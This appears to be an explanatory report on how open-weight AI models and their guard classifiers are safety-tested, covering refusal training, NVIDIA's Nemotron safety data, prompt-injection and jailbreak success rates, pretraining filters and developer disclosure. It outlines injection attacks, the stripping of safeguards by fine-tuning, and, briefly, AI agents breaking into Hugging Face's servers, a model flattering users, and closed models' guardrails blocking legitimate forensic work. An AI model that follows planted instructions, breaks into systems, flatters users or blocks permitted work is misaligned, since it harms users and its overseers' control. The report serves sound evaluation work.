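# Safety evaluation of open-weight frontier models and their guard classifiers

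## What is released with an open-weight model and what is left to the user

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, does not publish the weights, and people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. A commercial chatbot's protections come partly from how the developer trained the model and partly from software that the provider runs around it. People who download a model's weights often get only the trained behaviour. Anyone assessing the safety of an open-weight model therefore has to examine both the model and any guard the user chooses to add.

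### Weights and training

A model's weights are the numbers, or mathematical parameters, that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who copies the weights file has the whole working model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up about 61 gigabytes on disk and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

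Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence restrictions, although people often call these models "open source". Bengio and colleagues place release options on a scale from models nobody outside the company can use, through hosted apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code without restrictions on use.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and 2.1 million processor-hours. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including any knowledge of pathogens or software vulnerabilities. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning)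 and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. To keep a model from learning that knowledge, a developer has to filter the pretraining text. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, although a user can still supply the missing information while the model is running.

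Refusals and filtered knowledge are model-level safeguards, which are part of the weights and so come with every copy. System-level safeguards are controls outside the weights, such as a classifier that screens messages, a monitoring team or the power to close an account. They protect a deployment only if someone operates them there.

### What changes when the weights are public

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the inability to withdraw access, and the inability to monitor or moderate use. Much of the case for open release is based on the same properties. Researchers can study a model's internals, a hospital can keep patient records on site, and speakers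 of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, when the paper was written. A repository can delete a listing, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. If the developer releases a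 corrected version, it helps only those who choose to install it.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with a recent case at Anthropic. The company found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the conversations ran through its own service. When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer may receive no record of the conversation.

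Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A company that trains a model further on harmless business data may weaken its refusals by accident.

Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. But they add that these groups interact. One capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model, after which ordinary users need only download it. The skill required to remove safeguards is therefore a weak barrier once an altered copy is in circulation. Hardware requirements are a stronger barrier,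 at least for the largest models, which need substantial computing power to run.

Developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, so a cautious developer has to do its checks beforehand. Tse and colleagues, whose framework was produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

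### One request in two deployments

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. In a well-guarded closed service, the message arrives at the provider's servers under the user's account. An input classifier, a separate model that labels messages as allowed or not allowed under a policy, checks the message first and may block it. If the message passes, the main model may refuse to answer. If the model answers, an output classifier can check the answer and withhold it. The provider may also keep a record, so that a reviewer or an automated monitor can detect that the same account has asked forty related questions in a week and suspend the account.

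Only the refusal in that sequence comes from the weights. Providers commonly stack the other layers, though they differ in how many they run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or alert staff. It also describes monitoring across most of the company's internal and external deployments of its most advanced models. The provider can also tighten a filter the day after someone finds a way around it.

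The same request could instead go to an app that a company has built on a downloaded open-weight model. If the company has installed nothing else, the only obstacle is the model's refusal training, which depends on the company having an unaltered copy. If it has installed a guard classifier, the classifier also checks the message, but the company sets the policy and decides what happens to flagged messages. Nobody reviews accounts unless the company builds a system to do so.

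OpenAI says in its gpt-oss documentation that some developers and businesses will have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections around the models it serves itself. It therefore called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card", which describes a model together with its surrounding controls. Microsoft and NVIDIA give businesses a similar warning in joint guidance, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

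Many deployments fall between these two. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer a public model to customers, and that both cloud giants such as Amazon and specialist firms such as Together AI do so. A cloud host can screen messages and close accounts much as a closed provider would, but the model's developer no longer decides whether it does. Two hosts may serve identical weights with quite different protections, so a customer cannot tell from a model's name which protections apply.

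There is some disagreement about the value of a guard that its user can switch off. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Tse and colleagues agree that anyone with the weights can trivially disable an add-on guard, but they still recommend guards because they help to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give downstream developers something to build on. The two positions are compatible because a guard's value depends on who controls the server. A bank that runs a chatbot for its customers can put a guard in front of it that they cannot remove, whereas a person who runs the same model at home to do harm will leave the guard out. Evidence that a guard works well is therefore relevant to the bank but has almost no bearing on the risk from the person at home.

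Control over the guard can also help legitimate users, because a closed provider's customers cannot override its guardrails when they block legitimate work by mistake. According to CBS News, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to reverse-engineer the attack using leading closed models. The models' guardrails wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators turned to open-weight models.

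### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attack success rates

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. The attacker is the user, and the target is the model's refusal training, perhaps together with any classifiers around it.

In a prompt injection, which some authors call agent hijacking, an attacker, usually a third party, tries to redirect a model by hiding instructions in content it will process, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize the morning's emails, one of which tells the assistant to forward confidential documents to a stranger. The user may never see that instruction. The danger grows with the model's access to tools, because tools let a hijacked assistant act as well as write.

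Neither attack changes the weights, so both threaten closed and open-weight models. Tampering, where somebody alters the model itself, is mainly a problem for open-weight models, but some closed providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can erode its safeguards.

Researchers usually summarise such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim under a stated test. The rate depends partly on how many attempts the test allows. In one chart of developers' results for prompt injection, Bengio and colleagues count the proportion of attacks that succeed within ten attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5 per cent and ten attempts, that is about 40 per cent, so two documents could correctly give rates of 5 and 40 per cent for the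 same model under the same attack. Real attempts are seldom independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so the formula is only a rough guide. A reader also needs to know which attacks the testers used, who or what judged success, and whether a guard was running.

### Three kinds of evidence in a release document

Documents that accompany a model often present several kinds of safety information close together, and readers can easily confuse them. For example, the gpt-oss model card reports that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and later describes the refusal training. These passages describe what the developer did to make the model safer, but they do not establish how the finished model behaves. A filter can miss documents, and a model can learn to refuse familiar phrasings of a request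 while answering unfamiliar ones.

In the same card, OpenAI also reports how the model responded to disallowed requests, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions. These results measure how often a particular version of the model behaved in a particular way in a particular configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation), the tools available to the model and whether the weights have been modified. OpenAI also tested copies that it had fine-tuned for harmful capability. Results for the model as downloaded are relevant to ordinary users and to attackers who don't modify the weights. Estimating what a determined attacker could extract requires the results for the fine-tuned copies.

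A guard classifier is separate software from the model it accompanies, so its test results are separate too. Testers give the guard examples that people or other models have already labelled, and measure what share of the harmful ones it flags (its recall) and what share of the harmless ones it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate). These figures increasingly appear alongside those for models, since some developers publish a guard with their weights, a practice that Tse and colleagues commend. The figures show how well the guard sorts those examples, but not how the accompanying model behaves, and they do not apply to a deployment whose host never installed the guard.

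Measuring how often harmful requests get past both a model and its guard requires running the two together and attacking the combination. Suppose instead that they are tested separately, and that the model complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests and the guard misses 10 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of 2 per cent, but this holds only if both tests used comparable requests and the guard is no more likely to miss the requests that the model complies with than any others. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past the model's refusals may well have disguised it from the guard too, in which case the true rate could be anything up to 10 per cent.

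## Safety data used in training, and why it is not an evaluation

Refusal training uses examples that each pair a request with the kind of response the developer wants. Technical reports often describe these examples in detail, but the description shows only what the developer tried to teach.

NVIDIA is a useful case because it publishes long reports on its open-weight Nemotron models, along with much of their training data. Nemotron 3 comes in three sizes: Nano (30 billion parameters), Super (120 billion) and Ultra (550 billion). Nemotron 3.5 followed in October 2026.

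### From prompts to training examples

The first step is to collect prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA drew requests for unsafe content from two published datasets, Gretel Safety Alignment v1 and its own Nemotron Content Safety v2. It took common jailbreak techniques from two others, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. It also added safe prompts for balance, because a model that sees only harmful requests and refusals may learn to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming (over-refusal).

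For Super, NVIDIA kept the same four sources and added synthetic prompts, written by a language model. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), these were meant to provoke over-refusals, demographic bias and the reproduction of copyrighted text. NVIDIA also covered a wider range of jailbreaks and included prompt injection.

Each prompt then needs a response for the model to imitate, and developers working at this scale use language models to write most of these responses. For Nano, NVIDIA wrapped the unsafe prompts in templates that steered the responding model towards a suitable refusal. The templates for self-harm prompts encouraged the model to mention suicide prevention helplines.

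For Super, NVIDIA chose the type of response before generating any text. It assigned each prompt to a response mode based on what it already knew about the prompt and the predictions of several small classifiers, which detected signs such as self-harm risk or hidden instructions. One mode offers supportive resources, another refuses with a brief explanation, and a third answers the harmless part of a request while ignoring the malicious part. For example, if someone asks for a summary of a document that contains a planted instruction, the third mode gives only the summary. A model then wrote brief reasoning about why the request might be unsafe and what should constrain the answer, followed by a response based on that reasoning. The method follows deliberative alignment, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss.

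In the last step before training, NVIDIA ran the responses generated for both models' training data through a guard classifier and discarded those it flagged as unsafe. NVIDIA describes this classifier only as a content-safety or content-moderation classifier. It also applied a political filter to Nano's data, because its audits had found that some of the models generating its synthetic data occasionally sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The filter removed such examples by searching for phrases such as "our party". This search misses examples that make the same point in other words, and NVIDIA does not estimate how many remained.

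In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the approved responses, word by word. Safety is one of many subjects at this stage. Nano trained on more than 18 million examples and Super on more than 7 million, most of them about subjects such as mathematics, programming and tool use.

### Comparisons, rewards and simulated attacks

Imitation training shows a model only good responses, while preference training pairs a better response with a worse one for the same prompt. For Nano, NVIDIA used such pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses during later reinforcement learning. When the prompt was harmful, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was harmful. NVIDIA got the harmful responses partly by using jailbreaks and partly by prompting models directly and keeping the answers that a guard classifier flagged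 as unsafe. When the prompt was harmless, the preferred response was a helpful answer that the guard had passed, and the rejected one was a needless refusal. The candidate responses came from five open models, and NVIDIA randomly chose one pair per prompt.

Super's reinforcement learning used 21 environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score the model's responses. NVIDIA added two for safety, one to reduce over-refusals and one to improve resistance to jailbreaks. To find difficult jailbreaks, it ran an automated attack against an early version of Super that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, then trained the final model on the prompts that succeeded most often. An attacker who downloads the released weights can search for weaknesses that remain after this training.

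For Ultra, NVIDIA put more work into prompt injection. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an "agentic safety teacher", a copy of the model that specialises in resisting hidden instructions. In each training task, a user makes an ordinary business request that requires the agent to read a text, such as a support ticket, a product description or a résumé. The text contains an instruction to use a second, more sensitive tool that the user's task does not require. The attacks aim to cause unauthorised actions, changes to data, denial of service or data theft. NVIDIA generated them automatically, with Super as the attacker and Nano as the defender, and kept only those that succeeded against Nano.

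Ultra, the model NVIDIA released, was trained through distillation from more than ten specialised teachers. In distillation, the student writes a response and the relevant teacher scores every token of it. NVIDIA lists eleven benchmarks on which it compared student and teacher, and the results vary greatly. Distillation closed only 17 per cent of the gap between them on a set of expert-level questions, while the student overtook its teacher on two other benchmarks. Prompt injection is not among the eleven, so even if the teacher resisted every attack, that would not show how well Ultra resists them.

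### The results published with the models

NVIDIA's main results table for each of the three Nemotron 3 models covers reasoning, agentic tasks, chat and instruction following, long documents and multilingual ability, but includes no safety benchmark. NVIDIA compares Nano with gpt-oss-20b and Super with gpt-oss-120b on these capabilities. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss does include results for disallowed requests and jailbreaks. A reader choosing between Super and gpt-oss-120b can therefore compare their mathematics scores, but would have to run a new test to compare their refusals.

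NVIDIA set aside two benchmarks, PinchBench and ProfBench, to test Ultra's capabilities. It did not use them to monitor training or choose between versions of the model. It ran them only once, after the model was final, to check whether the improvements carried over to unfamiliar tasks. A set of attacks held back in the same way would give comparable evidence about safety.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA again lists safety among the abilities that fine-tuning develops. The evaluation areas it lists for Nemotron 3.5 Super are the usual ones, plus images and video. Ultra's training against prompt injection may not have carried over to the newer model. Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from the base version of Ultra, which had not yet been post-trained, and the specialist teachers NVIDIA names for it cover agentic tasks, reasoning, human preferences and vision.

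An outside test of Ultra suggests that a model's behaviour can be far from what a description of its training implies. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which presents a method for building defences around agents, first reports attacks on Ultra without any added defences. The attacks used tasks from the DTAP benchmark involving a computer's file system, finance and telecommunications. Direct attacks succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases. Indirect attacks, the kind that the agentic safety teacher was meant to resist, succeeded in 48.6 per cent.

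The second figure means that hidden instructions worked in 51 of 105 attempts, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. It doesn't prove that the safety training failed, because nobody tested a copy of Ultra without that training, and the original rate might have been higher. The researchers were also demonstrating a defence, which looks better when the starting point is vulnerable. Even so, this figure is more useful than the whole account of the teacher to a company planning to let Ultra read untrusted documents.

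### When one guard filters the data and grades the model

A developer may use a guard classifier to remove unsafe responses from a model's training data, and later use the same classifier to count the finished model's unsafe responses. The count will then tend to be too low, because the classifier misses the same kinds of failures that it missed when filtering the data.

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 training responses, of which 60 are openly harmful and 40 are harmful but disguised, for instance as fiction. The guard catches 95 per cent of the open ones but only 25 per cent of the disguised ones, an overall recall of 67 per cent. If it never flags a harmless response, 933 responses remain after filtering, and 33 are harmful, 30 of them disguised. Now suppose the model trained on these responses produces open and disguised harmful responses in the same proportions. About 3.5 per cent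 of its responses are harmful, but the same guard catches only about 10 in every 33 of them, so the measured rate is 1.1 per cent. The guard's recall has dropped to 31 per cent, even though the guard hasn't changed, because most of the remaining harmful responses are disguised.

Real models do not reproduce their training data this exactly, and the size of the error will vary. The problem is worse when the guard also helps build the preference pairs, as it did for Nano, because it influences which responses count as bad as well as which count as good.

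NVIDIA has graded a model with its own guard before. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes testing that earlier model with AEGIS, a set of test prompts and a guard classifier. NVIDIA published the percentage of answers that the guard classified as unsafe, next to the figure for Meta's Llama 3. This test measured a finished model, and the same report acknowledges that the model was susceptible to known jailbreaks. But NVIDIA not only trained the model but also wrote the definition of unsafe and made the prompts and the guard. If the guard missed the same kinds of unsafe answers that the designers of the safety training had overlooked, the percentage would not reveal it.

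A similar overlap could easily arise with the newer models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) notes that NVIDIA trained the guard Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B partly on Nemotron Content Safety v2. That dataset also supplied safety prompts for Nano and Super. Anyone who graded either model with this guard would be using a judge trained on much the same material as the model. NVIDIA does not identify the filter it used on the models' training data, so it is impossible to tell whether it was this guard.

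Ultra's training against prompt injection avoids this difficulty because it uses a fixed rule to judge the results. An attack counts as resisted unless the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. Clever wording cannot change how the rule is applied, but the rule is narrow, and NVIDIA used it for both training and evaluation. For example, a hidden line in a résumé might persuade the agent to praise an unqualified candidate in its summary. That attack would still count as resisted because the agent called no forbidden tool.

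Developers can reduce the problem by grading the finished model with a guard from another organisation, trained on different data. They can also have people label a random sample of responses, including ones the guard passed, which is the only way to estimate how much it misses.

### Filtering what a model learns in pretraining

The methods described so far shape how a model responds to dangerous requests. Pretraining filters are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove once learned.

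The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which tried to remove biological knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The researchers filtered the pretraining text in several stages, using less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model took. For comparison, 1 per cent of the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b is 21,000. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering significantly reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk. The main drawback was that the filter also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues' assessment is not independent, because Kyle O'Brien is an author of both papers.

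Casper and colleagues report, however, that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. It is hard to explain why the outcomes differed because model cards often omit how much text the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering used. Two filters with similar descriptions may differ greatly in both. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Removing 95 per cent of the dangerous documents may be enough for a small model, while a large one may still learn the dangerous material from the remaining 5 per cent.

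Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing text on an entire field of science or engineering can produce a safeguard that survives later tampering. Filtering for toxic language, for a willingness to refuse or for a narrow scientific topic does not seem to. A plausible explanation is that a field of science consists of many connected facts, which an attacker would have to supply again, while a model that already knows the language needs few examples to learn a manner of speaking. A narrow topic may be easy to restore because the model can work out much of it from the surrounding science that the filter left in place.

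Filtering training data is harder for cybersecurity than for biology. Most people who use a language model don't need detailed knowledge of pathogens, so a developer can remove it without making the product much less useful. But programming is one of the main uses of these models, and fixing a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as exploiting it. A filter strict enough to remove offensive skills would probably remove defensive skills too, and perhaps some ordinary programming ability. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

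A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter failed, and then have to start again. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, since models can sometimes infer things that no single document states. Showing that a model lacks some piece of knowledge therefore requires testing the finished weights, preferably by trying to restore the knowledge, as OpenAI did with its fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss.

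### Alice's claim about Nemotron 3.5

Companies other than a model's original developer can also supply safety data. In a press release carried by Business News This Week in October 2026, the company Alice announced that AI21, an AI developer, had trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further in environments that Alice had built. Alice claims that this raised the model's resilience to indirect prompt injection by 41 points, to a level "competing with GPT-6.1 Sol", and that the model kept its performance on ordinary tasks.

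An improvement of that size is plausible, because training on a particular type of attack often helps a model resist other attacks of that type. But the announcement doesn't name a benchmark or give the starting or final score. If "points" means percentage points of attacks resisted, a rise from 30 to 71 would leave 29 per cent of attacks succeeding, while a rise from 55 to 96 would leave 4 per cent. That difference matters to a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email.

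Alice also states that it built its environments both to train the model and to measure the result. It doesn't say whether the attacks used for measurement were new to the model. If they resembled the training attacks, the 41 points may mainly reflect the model learning to recognise Alice's style of attack. Alice sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in a large number. The result also comes from AI21's modified copy, and anyone who downloads the original weights from NVIDIA gets a model without the extra training.

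The same release describes a second project, in which Inflection AI trained Nemotron 3 Super to flatter users less and to avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment. Alice reports that the model's "alignment score" rose by 30 per cent but does not define the score. It also reports an unnecessary refusal rate of 1.6 per cent, which is useful because a model can look safer simply by refusing more.

### What readers can learn from published safety data

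A business can learn from a good description of safety data what behaviour to expect if the training worked. Super's response modes, for instance, show that NVIDIA wants the model to offer support to a user at risk of self-harm. A counselling service can decide whether this suits its policy, and then test whether the model behaves that way. The description also shows where testing should begin. Ultra's injection tasks come from business settings and involve an instruction to misuse a tool, so a tester might start with attacks that have a different aim.

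Publishing the training data itself lets researchers check whether it included a benchmark's prompts, in which case a high score might reflect memorization. They can also train a smaller model with and without the safety examples and measure the difference. NVIDIA released most of Nano's training data and many of its reinforcement learning environments. However, the post-training data listed in *Nemotron 3 Super* is aimed mainly at agentic abilities, so a researcher studying refusals would need to check what it contains.

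Even a developer as open as NVIDIA does not release all of its safety data. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a report on one of its guards, acknowledges that licences and privacy rules prevent NVIDIA from releasing part of the training and evaluation data. To rebuild Nano's safety data, a researcher would also need the guard that filtered it, since the set of examples would otherwise differ. In its model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA advises businesses that only want to use the model that safe deployment requires additional testing with data from the intended use.

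## What developers report about safety when they release weights

NVIDIA describes the safety training of its Nemotron 3 models at length, but its main results tables for these models contain no safety benchmark. Reviews of other developers' releases have also found gaps. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that current evaluation practices largely suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and use them to review 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. (A family is a group of related models that a developer releases under one name.) Only one family fulfilled approaches PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

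The research organisation RAND published this review in May 2026. The review holds developers to a new standard that it proposes, so a family that fell short did not necessarily break any agreed rule. The count also gives a small model the same weight as one close to the frontier. The developer of a family that fell short may still have published some safety results.

### Ten popular models from 2025

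Stephen Casper, a co-author of the RAND review, also led an earlier survey that gives more detail about individual models. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year. They took each organisation's most downloaded model and searched its technical report or model card for five kinds of safeguard: safety data curation, training that makes a model resist tampering, tampering evaluations, staged release, and provenance methods, which help trace a modified copy back to the original model.

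None of the ten models' documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance. The table gives the results for the other two safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Safety data curation | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
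| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote, not whether the safeguards worked, and they warn readers not to treat the table as a scorecard. IBM's dedicated section could describe a weaker filter than OpenAI's paragraph does. Some of the passages they counted cover safety fine-tuning but not the filtering of pretraining text, which may matter more for resisting tampering.

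The survey also leaves out safeguards and tests that apply equally to closed models, including ordinary tests of refusals and jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1 has no mention in any of the five categories, yet Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own peer-reviewed paper on R1 to illustrate how stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks. The survey doesn't cover guard classifiers either, although Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had all published one.

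Casper and colleagues also examined image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Of the reports on these models, only those on FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety data curation.

### Why gpt-oss stands out

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) observed that public information did not suggest that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month. In the accompanying paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), Wallace and colleagues argue that testing only the released version of an open-weight model is a serious flaw, because a determined attacker may fine-tune it. OpenAI therefore also tested fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss and published the results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

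OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results and made 17 recommendations, six of which it classed as highly urgent. Of the 17, seven were about drawing out the model's full capabilities and six were for more evaluations and benchmarks. According to METR, OpenAI then ran experiments in response to the reviewers' advice.

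METR reviewed only whether OpenAI's method could establish that a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b would reach the company's "High" capability threshold in two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and cybersecurity. METR did not assess the model as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for deciding whether to release gpt-oss under its own internal framework, without external oversight. METR's account answers part of this criticism, since outsiders did influence the tests, but advising on tests is different from overseeing the release decision. Transformer also objects that OpenAI's standard shifts over time. OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and every new release raises the level of danger against which the next one is compared. Tse and colleagues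 are similarly concerned that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each one looks acceptable.

### What silence can mean

Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability. Transformer notes that neither company presented comparable evaluations, though they may have run some privately. Casper and colleagues give three possible reasons for such gaps: the developer didn't use a technique, used it but didn't document it, or had no effective method available.

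A judgment of the developer's conduct depends heavily on which of these is true. The answer matters less to a hospital choosing a model, because the hospital cannot use a result it has never seen. Either way, it has to run the test itself, find an outside test or accept the uncertainty.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than complete silence. Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses 98 per cent of plainly harmful requests but resists only 40 per cent of jailbreak attempts. If it publishes only the first figure, everything in the model card is true, but the model looks much safer than the developer knows it to be. If developers are more willing to publish good results than bad ones, the public record will be too favourable. If they listed every test they ran, including those whose results they withheld, readers would at least know where to be careful.

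### Grades for companies that release weights

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey, which can reveal unpublished work. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The table gives the overall results and three of the areas for five companies that release weights.

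| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− | No |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have both published weights, each received a C overall. But the risk-assessment grade is for a company's current flagship model, and both companies' flagships are closed. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment therefore doesn't cover its work on gpt-oss.

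Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities, independent review and testing by outsiders before release. Z.ai and Alibaba both failed this category. They did better on current harms, which is based partly on public safety benchmarks, and the Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's benchmark performance as stronger than expected. A company can evidently do little visible testing of its own and still produce a model that performs acceptably on outside tests. Meta showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher for risk assessment than for current harms.

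The overall grade combines a company's openness about testing with several other things. The information-sharing area covers whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, but it has no separate indicator for publishing refusal or jailbreak results. The current-harms area includes an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. The evidence for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), lists Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as fully released without tamper-resistant safeguards, while the entries for some closed models record only that the weights are protected. A developer that publishes weights is therefore likely to do worse on this indicator, however thoroughly it reports its tests.

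The experts chose their own weightings, and the institute averaged their grades, so the difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful. The gap between Meta and Mistral is large enough to take more seriously. All five grades predate GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released more cautiously than its earlier models.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. It gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments.

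Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai built the model by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, without pretraining a new one or changing the architecture. The rewards for finding flaws worked as intended, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than Z.ai had planned.

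The company published scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known vulnerabilities in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6 per cent) and Anthropic's best model. (DeepLearning.AI says that model is Mythos 5, but Axios says it is Fable 5.) On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on real vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent but well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5 per cent.

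A model can apparently earn a substantial ExploitBench score for partial progress, so the score is not the percentage of targets that the model can take over. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent in Z.ai's tests. But DeepLearning.AI reports that when the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks. The two tests may have used different settings.

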